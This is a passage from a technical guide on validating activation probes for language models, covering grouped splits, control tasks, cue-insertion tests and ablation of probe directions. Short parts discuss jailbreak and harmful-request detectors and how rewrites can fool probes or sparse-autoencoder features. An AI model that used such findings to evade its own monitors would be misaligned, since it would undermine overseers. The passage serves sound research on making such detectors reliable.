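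| Cues | Cells per label | Cells in total | Items at 100 per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 400 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | 6,400 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 204,800 |

Some cells, such as verbatim recall of unfamiliar text, will also stay empty however many rewrites the researcher makes.

Statisticians reduce the number of cells with fractional factorial designs, which fill only a chosen subset. The full design for the label and seven cues has 256 cells, but 16 are enough to ensure that no single cue or pair of cues predicts the label. At 100 items per cell, that is 1,600 items instead of 25,600. However, certain sets of three cues together still predict the label perfectly. A linear probe could exploit such a set only if the activations had a direction for that combination, so this is a smaller risk than leaving four of the seven cues out of the design.

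## Held-out combinations and grouped splits

Even with a well-crossed dataset, the test items should contain something absent from the probe's training items, such as a new combination of topic and format. A test on near-copies of the training items means little. Combinations can also be new to the language model. If the parts of a question never appeared together in the model's training data, the model is unlikely to have memorised a direct link between them.

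Researchers use "held out" for combinations that are new to the language model and for combinations that are new to the probe. The first kind helps to justify a label, while the second tests what the probe has learned. A combination can be new to one but not the other. For example, a famous riddle can be new to the probe even if it appeared thousands of times in the language model's training data.

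### Questions whose parts never met in the model's training

To say which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model should find the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But it could also answer "the United States" because it associates the actress with that country.

Yang and colleagues built the SOCRATES dataset (2024) to exclude such associations. It has 7,232 two-step questions whose first entity (here the actress) and final answer never occur together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. The collection stands in for the models' training data, which developers rarely publish. In an earlier dataset of two-step questions, 85% were open to shortcuts.

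The best models, answering without written reasoning, succeeded on about 80% of the questions whose intermediate answer was a country, but on only about 6% of those where it was a year. If such results were used as labels, with equal numbers of both question types, 93% of the successes would have a country as the intermediate answer. A probe that detected only the type of the intermediate answer would predict success or failure correctly 87% of the time.

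Filtering by co-occurrence excludes one shortcut, the direct association between the first entity and the answer, but it doesn't prove that the model combined two facts. The real training data may contain a link that the stand-in collection lacks. A model may also guess the United States from the rest of the question, because that country has hosted the Summer Olympics most often. Replacing the actress with a generic subject, as PRISM does, would expose this guess. Names can also hint at a country, as in the Swedish-sounding example earlier, but hardly ever at a year of birth, which may explain part of the gap between 80% and 6%.

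Finding the intermediate answer in the activations doesn't show that the model used it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises evidence that models often retrieve this answer correctly and then fail to use it in higher layers. A better test is a distractor whose first entity leads to a different intermediate answer and therefore a different final one.

Invented facts give more control than filtering. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, controlled the whole training corpus so that the intermediate entity of a test question appeared in no two-step training example. A standard transformer answered almost none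 of these questions. Two variants of a design that explicitly passes on the intermediate entity answered nearly all of them, but only when trained to predict just the answer. When the design was trained on every token, as language models are, its performance improved and then declined.

A model that rarely combines facts also produces unreliable labels. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put all the facts in the prompt: three birth years, three statements that two people were born in the same year, and a question. The best models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, where guessing gives 33.3%. Suppose a model works out a share c of the questions and picks one of three answers at random on the others:

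c + (1 − c)/3 = 0.50, so c = 0.25

Half of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses. Stronger models do better. Redwood Research found that, without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of a new set of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. But outside researchers can't read either model's activations.

These questions can support only the conceptual label. A wrong answer doesn't establish surface processing, because the model may lack a fact, and neither does a right answer to an unfiltered question, which either kind of processing could produce. Taking the surface class from unfiltered questions would also make fame a cue to the label, because entities that never occur together are probably less famous than those that do.

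### How versions of one item leak into the test set

The earlier labelling rule gives each item eleven versions: an anchor, five paraphrases and five distractors. If all of them enter the dataset and a random split puts 80% of the texts in training, the chance that none of the other ten versions of a test text's item is in training is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

When versions of the same source item appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can learn to recognise each source. A linear probe can usually fit any set of labels when there are fewer training examples than activation dimensions. If the versions of an item share a label, the probe can then classify the test versions correctly by recognising their source, without any information about processing.

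If the versions have opposite labels, the same overlap lowers the score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used two versions of each example, one where the prompt conflicted with the model's memory and one where it didn't. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. With that split, the probe at layer 8 scored 24.4%, well below chance. Splitting by example raised its accuracy to 56%. The best layer reached about 88%, so a leaky split can also lead the researcher to choose the wrong layer.

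A grouped split puts all versions of a source item in the same set, either training or test. Choosing a layer or the size of the penalty on large weights requires a third set of groups for validation, because a test set used for those choices no longer gives a fair score.

It is hard to know what to group by. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a split that kept each "family" of texts together. No complete text or family appeared in both training and test, but all 114,321 test rows were built on phrases that also appeared in training, and the phrase determined the label. The dataset's records had contained this figure from the start, but no one had read it. It is therefore worth recording the source, template, topic and writer of every item, and having the program stop if training and test share a value in the relevant field.

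Leakage does not always change the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes that detect errors in problems, and grouping the split by original problem changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 across five models. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found that 68% of its test cases shared a source rule with training. Removing them hardly affected the overall AUROC (0.956 versus 0.962), but in one of the 19 domains it fell from 0.909 to 0.731. That drop may be partly chance, because only 31 cases remained in the domain and the lower score has a standard error of about 0.09. A random split could still be unsafe on another dataset, and the researcher has to run the grouped split to find out.

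### Withholding whole combinations

A grouped split can still put problems of the same type, format and topic in both the training and test sets. The researcher can test for broader generalization by withholding whole combinations of type, format and topic from training.

Suppose a dataset uses three operations, three topics and three templates (a story, a dialogue and a list). That makes 27 combinations, with 20 items in each. The table shows which template the researcher withholds from training for each operation and topic:

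| Operation | Money | Cooking | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing amounts | list | dialogue | story |
| Tracking who has an object | dialogue | story | list |
| Ordering events | story | list | dialogue |

The probe trains on 18 combinations (360 items) and is tested on the other nine (180 items). The training set includes every operation with every template but leaves out, for example, lists about comparing amounts of money. Rotating the table twice more puts each combination in the test set once.

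As in any crossed design, both labels should be equally common in every combination. If 80% of the stories, 50% of the dialogues and 20% of the lists are conceptual, a probe that detects only the template can score 70%, even on held-out combinations, because every template appeared in training. Holding out combinations exposes a probe that has learned a separate answer for each combination, but not one that relies on a single feature such as the template.

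Withholding all the lists is a stricter test, because the probe can't have learned how often lists are conceptual. Withholding an operation is also stricter, because the probe must generalize to an operation it hasn't seen. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* similarly trained probes on four types of error and found that they still detected a fifth. If a process probe fails on a new operation, it may have learned a shortcut, or the model may perform that operation differently. Adding examples of the operation to the training set, then testing on new templates, helps to distinguish the two.

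### Leaving out one memorised passage at a time

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, applied the same idea to verbatim memory. A probe trained on one memorised passage and one edited version of it can separate them perfectly by detecting particular tokens. They therefore tested each probe on a passage that was not in its training data.

The memorised passages were mostly software licences, with some Python code, a Creative Commons notice and "lorem ipsum" filler text. Each had an edited control that the model had not memorised. The researchers made 24 variants of every passage and control by adding a different neutral prefix to each, then took the last token's activation at each layer. They trained a logistic probe on all passages but one, tested it on the 24 memorised and 24 control variants of the passage left out, and repeated this for each passage.

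They used two nulls. One shuffled the training labels, and as expected, accuracy stayed near 50%. The other trained the probe to separate the first edited control from a second edited version, neither of which the model had memorised. This shows how well a probe can distinguish two rewrites when memorisation cannot help. The gap at layer d is

g_d = accuracy(original against edited) − accuracy(edited against edited)

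| Model | Passages | Edited-against-edited accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 0.46 to 0.57 across layers | +0.347 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | about 0.7 in the middle layers | +0.191 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | about 0.8 in the middle layers | +0.297 |

An accuracy of 80% on a held-out passage would be unremarkable for Mistral, because a probe could do about as well with two sets of rewrites that the model had not memorised.

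### Original text against edited text

Subtracting the second null leaves in the effect of any trait that all the edited versions share. Both texts in that null are edited, so the trait cannot help tell them apart. In the main comparison, only the controls have the trait, so it matches the label exactly.

One such trait is refusal. The MIT licence begins "Permission is hereby granted", while its two controls begin "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions" and "Authorization is hereby withheld, universally and permanently". A probe that detected refusal could separate the original from the first control but not the two controls from each other. The controls also aren't paraphrases in the sense used earlier, because they reverse the meaning.

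Predictability is another such trait. For a seven-passage version of the Pythia test, each original had to average a log-probability above −2.0 per token (perplexity below 7.4), and each control had to average below −3.0 (perplexity above 20). A text can be predictable without being memorised, so the probe may have detected predictability rather than memorisation.

An untrained network provides direct evidence that the subtraction is incomplete. Rupa and Andy ran the seven-passage test on Pythia-70M with random weights, which cannot have memorised anything. The average gap was still +0.188, compared with +0.323 after pretraining.

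The gap changes differently across layers in the two networks, so subtracting one average from the other would be too simple. In the untrained network, it was largest in the first layer, at +0.327, and fell to −0.042 by the last. In the pretrained network, it peaked at +0.643 in layer four and was still +0.241 in layer six, the last. Rupa and Andy therefore rely on the deeper layers. But a trained model can carry information about refusal or predictability into those layers. The untrained network has never learned to compute that information, so it controls only for what a network can pass on from the tokens without training.

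Two other checks narrow down the cue the probes use. When the memorised and control texts shared a prefix and had similar vocabulary, accuracy on held-out Pythia texts fell to between 59.0% and 72.7%, above chance but well below the last layer's 99.2% in the main test. A GPT-2 Medium probe classified only 14.9% of 19 unfamiliar legal passages as memorised, so legal style alone does not explain its success.

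The strongest check uses only unedited text. Rupa and Andy sampled 4,000 documents from the Pile, the public collection on which Pythia was trained. They ranked the documents by how many tokens the model reproduced correctly, took the top 30 as memorised, and drew controls with the same mix of sources from the bottom. The gap peaked at +0.413, and at the layer where it peaked, the probe scored 96.5%, while probes with shuffled labels averaged 55.6%.

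Editing cannot explain this result, but predictability might, because repetitive code is easy to continue without having memorised it. The model reproduced 98.0% of the tokens in the top documents and 35.3% in the controls. The controls were also in the training collection, so the label records whether the model reproduced the text, not whether it had seen it. Of the 30 top documents, 28 came from GitHub, so the check provides little evidence about other kinds of text.

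A cleaner comparison uses the same text and varies only whether the model trained on it. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) used this comparison to check a memorisation signal based on how much higher a probability one model assigns to each token than a model with less exposure to the text does. Scores from a pair of Pythia-2.8B models identified the tokens that Pythia-6.9B predicted better after training on the text, with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's confidence alone scored 0.48, which is a good reason not to treat predictable text as memorised.

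The researcher could randomly split a set of new passages into two halves and train a separate model repeatedly on each. Each passage would then be memorised by one model and new to the other, so its wording could not predict its label across the pair. Each model should have its own probe, tested on passages left out of that probe's training, because a probe trained on activations from both models might learn to tell the models apart.

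### Seven passages are not 336 examples

In the seven-passage test, each passage has 24 memorised and 24 control variants, which makes 336 test activations. But the prefixes only repeat the same seven comparisons in slightly different settings, so the test has only seven independent units for judging whether the probe works on a new memorised passage.

A standard formula shows how repetition reduces the amount of information. With N results in groups of m, and a correlation ρ between results in the same group, the effective number is

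n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is 336 variants and m is 48 variants per passage. Even a correlation of 0.1 between variants of the same passage reduces the effective sample size to 59, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 14. If all variants of a passage succeed or fail together, it is 7, the number of passages. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.016 if the variants are treated as independent and 0.11 if the sample size is taken to be seven.

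For GPT-2 Medium, resampling the prefixes gave a 95% interval of +0.184 to +0.203 for the average gap. When the researchers left out one passage at a time, the gap stayed positive but ranged from +0.095 to +0.250. The narrower interval covers only how the gap might vary with other prefixes before the same seven passages. Refitting the Pythia probe with five random seeds moved the gap by less than 0.001, which is even weaker evidence about new passages.

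Rupa and Andy also report that the gaps in four sizes of Pythia are 5.1 to 8.2 standard deviations above the shuffled-label null. These standard deviations are across layers, which all process the same passages. A test that counts passages gives weaker evidence. If the probe had no real advantage, all seven passages would still favour it with probability 1/2⁷, or 0.8%.

Even seven may be too high, because four of the passages are software licences. The code, web and filler passages provide a stricter test, because holding one out leaves no other passage of its kind in training. The GPT-2 Medium probe classified all three perfectly at its best layer.

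The remedy is to resample whole sources. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, after a random split had inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model. A process dataset should likewise resample source items, or templates if the goal is to test whether the probe works on new templates. Adding prefixes can make the estimate for each passage more stable, but measuring how much the result varies between passages requires more passages.

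### How many kinds of example the probe needs

Adding more sources of the same kind may not help a probe with a kind missing from training. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured this for three labels: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each label covered four to six kinds of conversation. Language models wrote the training examples, and the probes used activations from Gemma-3-27B.

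Checkervarty fitted a curve to each probe's AUROC after n training examples:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

L is the starting level, U the level the probe approaches, and k the steepness. At n = m the probe has made half of its total gain, so m is the "half-gain size". The table gives medians:

| Label | Half-gain size, examples of the tested kind only | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Gain kept without the tested kind | AUROC on the other kinds after training on one |
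|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 7 | 8 | 95% | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 7 | 18 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Instruction followed | 11 | 117 | 67% | 0.80 |

A single kind of example was about equally easy to learn under all three labels. The instruction label needed far more mixed data because examples of one kind helped little with another. Refusing a harmless question and answering from an outdated document are both failures to follow an instruction, but they apparently have little in common that a linear probe can use.

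Surface processing may resemble the instruction label, since it includes copying tokens, recalling a passage, guessing from a name and picking the last noun. Checkervarty offers a rough rule for the extra data. With K kinds and an average transfer AUROC of T, multiply the half-gain size for a single kind by

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

With five kinds, a transfer AUROC of 0.60 and a half-gain size of 10, R is 4.2, so the mixed set needs about 42 examples to reach half its gain and several times as many to approach its final level. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured multiplier in 12 of 14 cases on real conversations, but in only 8 of 13 on generated ones. The half-gain sizes are also uncertain, and their intervals span more than a factor of ten on a third of the curves.

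Transfer was higher between generated kinds of text than between real ones under all three labels (0.80 against 0.59 for instructions), perhaps because the generated kinds shared the style of the model that wrote them. High transfer can therefore be misleading, and a researcher measuring it for a process label should use different writers for training and testing. The three labels in the study describe the text, so a label for the model's processing may need more data.

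There may be more than one kind of verbatim memory. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M until it had memorised a new string, then applied a probe trained on naturally memorised passages. The probe scored 50% at every layer but one, where it reached 52.1%. This result comes from one string in a very small model, but it suggests that a probe whose only surface examples are answers planted by fine-tuning might miss text memorised during pretraining. The training set should therefore include both kinds.

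## Testing what the trained probe has learned

A probe that works on new templates and topics may still not detect how the model processes a text. The wording may reveal the label, or the probe may have memorised its training labels or be responding to a cue that accompanies one kind of processing. Even if the probe detects the right property, that property may be a by-product that doesn't affect the model's answers. Each possibility needs a separate test.

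### Text-only baselines

To test whether wording alone predicts the label, a researcher can train a classifier on the text without the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this for probes that detect unsafe prompts. It converts each prompt into word counts, weights rare words more heavily than common ones, and fits a logistic regression using the same training and test folds as the probe. It also tries other text classifiers and compares the probe with the best of them, which uses characters instead of words. Using the best baseline is good practice because almost any probe looks impressive compared with a weak one.

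A word-count baseline sometimes outperforms a probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts detected jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) with an AUROC of 0.981, while probes on two models reached 0.932 and 0.669. For sentiment, the probes did better, at about 0.97 compared with 0.834 for word counts. The comparison was not quite equal, because the probes had been transferred from another model without new labels. For toxicity, the baseline's AUROC rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled texts to about 0.90 with 5,000, so the probe and the baseline should train on the same examples.

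A harder comparison uses texts whose wording suggests the wrong label. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and whether it changes something, as a booking does. They used 1,600 requests for training and 920 for the main test.

They then tested the same probes on 220 misleading requests. One request stated that a report titled "Current Stock" listed 44 cables and asked how many cables the report listed. The title suggests that the model has to look up live data, but the answer is already in the request. The baselines used words and word pairs, words plus character sequences, or E5, a separate neural network that represents a whole text as one vector.

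| Classifier | Ordinary requests, all three labels right | Misleading requests, all three labels right | Misleading requests, targeted label right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B probe | 94.0% | 60.5% | 79.1% |
| Words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% | 61.8% |
| Words and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% | 62.3% |
| E5 vectors | 84.1% | 37.3% | 62.3% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% |

The probe's lead over the best baseline grew from 8 points to 22 when the wording was misleading, and probes on three other models did about as well. This is good evidence that probes can detect more than vocabulary. But the probe also lost a third of its accuracy. On 41 of the 220 requests, it got the targeted label right and at least one of the others wrong, so part of the loss involved labels that the misleading wording was not meant to affect.

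Choo and colleagues' labels describe the request, not the model's processing. For a probe meant to detect processing, outperforming a word-count baseline is weaker evidence, because the probe may be using the text's topic or difficulty. A stronger baseline is a probe trained to predict the first model's labels from a second model's activations, which contain information about the text but not about how the first model processed it. If this baseline does as well as the real probe, either the labels can be predicted from the text or the two models process the items similarly.

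### Control tasks

A flexible probe can learn labels that have nothing to do with what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that predict parts of speech. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. The only way to learn the task is to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined

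selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's extra 0.1 point on the real task is therefore no reason to prefer it. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may just reflect how easily the probe can recognise individual words there.

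Hewitt and Liang's reasoning assumes that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by repeating the control task on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8%, and a neural network probe's fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. If success had come from the probes alone, their accuracy should have stayed the same. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the model's activations make words easy to recognise, rather than that the probe is too flexible.

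Li and colleagues also tried a third method, which trains a prompt prefix so that GPT-2 outputs the tag itself. It had the lowest selectivity of the three, which would make it the worst probe. But it also learned the least from the random network on the real task, which counts in its favor. Its accuracy there was 13.1%, compared with 38.8% and 47.9% for the other two. Researchers should report both checks, since they can rank the methods differently.

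Random control labels for a process probe have to be assigned according to something that occurs in both training and test, such as the template or the final word. If each source item gets its own random label and the split keeps sources together, no probe can do better than chance on the test set, however flexible it is.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used the position of a token. They took activations from a model's written reasoning and inserted them one at a time into a prompt that asked for just the answer. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. Earlier positions recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. Across 25 tasks, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.836 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 on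 Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers subtracted the AUROC of two control probes:

| Control labels | Selectivity, Llama | Selectivity, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| One random label for all activations at the same position | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Real labels, shuffled among activations at the same position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The second control keeps the success rate at each position the same, and the real probe beat it in all 50 combinations of task and model, so position doesn't explain the results. But the margin was sometimes tiny. One Qwen probe beat the control by 0.042, and its AUROC was only 0.524, which makes it useless as a detector. The controls also don't account for other properties of the token. Activations at tokens that state a result may recover the answer more often, and a probe could learn to recognise those tokens. Shuffling the labels among tokens of the same kind would test this.

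### Why selectivity misses a cue that follows the label

Suppose again that every conceptual item has a question mark and no surface item does. A probe that detects only question marks scores 100% on the real labels and 50% on random ones, so its selectivity is 50 points, the highest possible. A probe that detects the type of processing gets the same scores. Random labels are unrelated to both the question mark and the processing, so they can't show which one the probe was using.

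In the ally trials of Jayabahu's secret-bit game, training a probe for the true bit produces the same weights as training it for the prescribed answer, so no control task can show which of the two the probe has learned.

Shuffling within groups, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did with positions, can detect a cue that the researcher already suspects. In the earlier example, the presence of a number agreed with the label on 380 of 400 items. The researcher can shuffle the real labels separately among items with numbers and items without. A classifier that detects only numbers scores 95% before and after the shuffle, so its selectivity falls to zero.

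This control can reveal a problem with a probe but can hardly rule one out, so conflict items are still necessary. Even a perfect process probe could score only 5 points above the control, because numbers already predict 95% of the labels. If the cue matched the label on every item, shuffling would change nothing, and every probe would have a selectivity of zero.

### Inserting cues into the text

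A more direct test adds a suspected cue to a text and checks whether the score changes. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied this test to the features of sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many parts. Earlier researchers had called a feature a "reasoning feature" if it was more active on written reasoning than on other text. Ma and colleagues required three things of a genuine one:

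- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- It does not respond to other text that merely contains typical phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- It stays active when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary or style but keeps the reasoning.

They compared two collections of written reasoning with ordinary web text and selected the 100 features that differed most. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted a few into 64-token passages of web text. They tried putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, replacing existing words, and inserting short sequences or tokens with their usual context. They measured the effect as

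d = (mean activation with insertion − mean activation without) / pooled standard deviation

and classified each feature by its largest effect across all the methods. The third column below assumes bell-shaped distributions and gives the chance that a passage with inserted tokens scores higher than one without. The last column covers 14 main configurations, which combined three models with different layers and the two reasoning collections.

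| Class | Effect size | Chance of a higher score | Share of candidate features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8, p < 0.01 | at least 71% | 23% to 66% |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | 64% to 71% | 6% to 16% |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | 56% to 64% | 14% to 25% |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or not significant | below 56% | 10% to 55% |

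Inserted tokens activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates when all three token-driven classes are counted. Eight more configurations brought the total to 22. The share ranged from 43% to 83% in the six that used three other models, and was 95% and 96% in the two that ranked the features in other ways.

Given these results, separating reasoning from other text is not enough to call a feature a reasoning feature. But the top of the range includes small effects, and taking the largest effect across several methods tends to inflate it. In one configuration, insertion raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text, but raised the median only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text. The inserted tokens evidently produced some very high activations without making a typical passage activate like reasoning text. Inserting random tokens for comparison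 would show how much any disturbance raises the activation.

### Searching for rewrites that fool the feature

Ma and colleagues then tested up to 20 context-dependent features in each main configuration, 248 in all. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and examples that activated each feature most strongly, and had it suggest what the feature detects and look for counterexamples to the feature's link with reasoning.

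A search for counterexamples generated text without reasoning that was meant to activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that were meant not to. Text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if it reached at least half the feature's highest activation on the original examples, and a paraphrase counted as a miss if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early if it found three false alarms and three misses. None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

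This test is strict, as Ma and colleagues intended. A search for counterexamples shows that a feature can fail, but not how often it does. A detector that fails on 5% of rewrites could still be useful, but a search of 100 rewrites would find at least three failures 88% of the time.

A process probe also shouldn't be required to give the same output for every paraphrase. A model may process a question conceptually in one wording and use a shortcut in another, and the probe's output should then change. Inserted words can change the processing too, as when adding "wait" to a model's reasoning may cause it to check its work. A change in the probe's output is therefore an error only if a retest gives the rewrite the same label as the original.

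A fairer procedure is to fix a set of rewrites in advance and report the probe's error rate on them, as Choo and colleagues did with their misleading requests. Adaptive search is still useful for finding cues that the researcher can then add to the training set. The failure of harmful-request probes on harmless rewrites, described earlier, was large enough to show up in a fixed set.

### Whether the sparsity argument applies to linear probes

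Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for sparse autoencoders to favour cues. They suppose that reasoning text produces the activation

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue such as the word "wait", and g is a part that varies from text to text and spreads over k − 1 other directions. An autoencoder represents h by a list of coefficients z, and its training penalises large coefficients. In their simplified version, it minimises

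‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The columns of W are the k directions. The solution moves every coordinate of h towards zero by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero.

Suppose λ/2 is 0.2, both parts of h have a length of about 1, and g spreads over 100 directions. The cue's coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The coordinates of g are typically only about 0.1 in size, so nearly all of them become zero. The representation keeps about 1% of the squared length of g, which holds the rest of the information about the reasoning.

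A linear probe does not penalize small coordinates. If reasoning always added 0.1 to each of the 100 directions, a probe could sum these small values into a signal as strong as the cue. An autoencoder restricted to the original 100 directions would drop all of these values, although a trained one might learn a single feature for such a regular pattern.

In Ma and colleagues' model, however, g has no regular pattern and averages zero, so the cue is the only consistent difference between the classes. A linear probe would therefore also mostly find the cue. A process that looks different in every text is hard for any linear method, sparse or not, to detect.

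The insertion and rewriting tests can be applied directly to linear probes, using the probe's score in place of the feature's activation. The 45% to 90% figure does not apply to probes, because it describes individual features and a probe can combine thousands of them. Ma and colleagues leave open the possibility that information about reasoning is spread across many features.

### Removing or adding the probe's direction

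The tests so far concern what the probe responds to. To find out whether the model uses the same information, the researcher has to change the activation and let the remaining layers run. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, removing its direction gives

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses a gentler variant that sets the coordinate to its average, μ·ŵ, instead of zero. Adding the direction gives h′ = h + αŵ, where α sets the strength.

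Any change to an activation can disturb a model, so the effect of removing a probe's direction needs to be compared with the effect of removing random directions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) studied a behaviour called derailing, which occurred in 21 of 50 responses. Removing the fitted direction reduced this to 9, while removing a random one reduced it to 19. The random removal still changed the text of 42 responses, so it did affect the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the direction of a truth probe changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% for random features of a sparse autoencoder.

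A random direction can be too weak a baseline, because activations vary little along most directions and removing one of those barely changes anything. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, therefore also used random directions along which activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction.

The data used to test a direction should be separate from the data used to fit it. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), removing three fitted directions cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8% when the same data was used for fitting and testing. With separate data, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

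### Why the best classifier may be a poor lever

A probe's weights can differ from the direction in which the classes differ. Suppose the process signal y is +1 or −1 and appears in the first coordinate together with noise n, while the second coordinate contains only the noise:

h = (y + n, n)

Suppose the activations are (y + n, n), where y is the signal and n is noise. A probe with weights (1, −1) cancels the noise and recovers y exactly, but the class averages differ only in the first coordinate. Removing the probe's direction leaves (y/2 + n, y/2 + n), so half the signal remains in the first coordinate and the other half is now in the second.

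In real models, a probe's weights can point in a different direction from the difference of class averages. Mehrafarin and Konstas's probe weights had a median cosine of 0.30 on Llama and 0.23 on Qwen with a vector almost identical to that difference. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared the two kinds of direction as ways to make Llama-3.1-70B use tools less. The linear probe classified perfectly, but average tool use was 1.235 when steering with the probe's direction, 0.235 with the difference of averages and 1.680 with a random direction. A causal test of a probe should therefore include both the probe's direction and the difference of averages.

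Another problem is that removing one direction may leave the information in place. Jiang gives the example of an activation that records the same signal twice, h = (y, y). If the probe uses the first coordinate, removing it leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. The model's performance collapses if the model was using the first coordinate and stays the same if it was using the second, so neither result shows whether the model needed y.

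After a probe's direction was removed from small networks trained to count brackets or track whether a sum is odd or even, a refitted probe recovered the original accuracy in every case that Jiang checked. The remedy is to keep fitting probes and removing their directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the model's drop in accuracy with the drop from removing equally many random directions. This repeated removal reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with under 3% for random directions. These were small models fine-tuned on formal tasks, and the method can't remove information stored in a nonlinear form.

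### Tracking memorisation without driving it

Rupa and Andy removed the direction of their memorisation probe from the fourth layer of Pythia-70M. In the test that leaves out one passage at a time, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the edited-text null fell from +0.643 to +0.161. The model still recited the passages, though. The passages' average log-probability fell by between 0.053 and 0.116 nats per token, which lowers the typical token's probability by at most 11%. For the MIT licence, even the largest of these drops would only lower that probability from about 0.54 to 0.48. On other text, the average log-probability fell by 0.025 nats per token.

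The probe probably detects a side effect of recall. When a model has memorised a passage, its activations may show high confidence or familiarity in addition to whatever produces the next word. Erasing this side effect would leave recall intact because the model doesn't use it to produce the next word.

The reverse also happened in a small network that the researchers trained to memorise planted strings. Editing its weights cut the probability of recall from 0.978 to below 0.0001, but a probe could still identify the memorised items perfectly.

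The Pythia result shows that this direction, at this layer, contributes little to reciting the text. It does not prove that the model recalls the text without using the information. The gap remained positive, and later layers partly rebuilt it, so the average over all layers fell only from +0.323 to +0.193. By Jiang's argument, other directions may also contain the same signal.

Mehrafarin and Konstas found a similar gap between detection and control. Their probes worked across questions, but pointing the last activation of the prompt along a direction averaged over each task left Llama's accuracy at 46%. Using a separate direction for each question raised it to 85%. The researchers built each of these directions from activations they had already seen produce the correct answer to that question, which makes the gain less surprising.

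For a process probe, a change in accuracy is hard to interpret, as it was in the steering experiments by Hong and colleagues and by Sahoo and colleagues. The distractors allow a more specific prediction. If the direction controls the type of processing, steering towards surface processing should make the model repeat the original answer more often when the meaning has changed, and steering towards conceptual processing should make it do so less often. General damage to the model would also produce other wrong answers. The correct options should be balanced so that a push towards one answer isn't mistaken for a change in processing.

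### What each result supports

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
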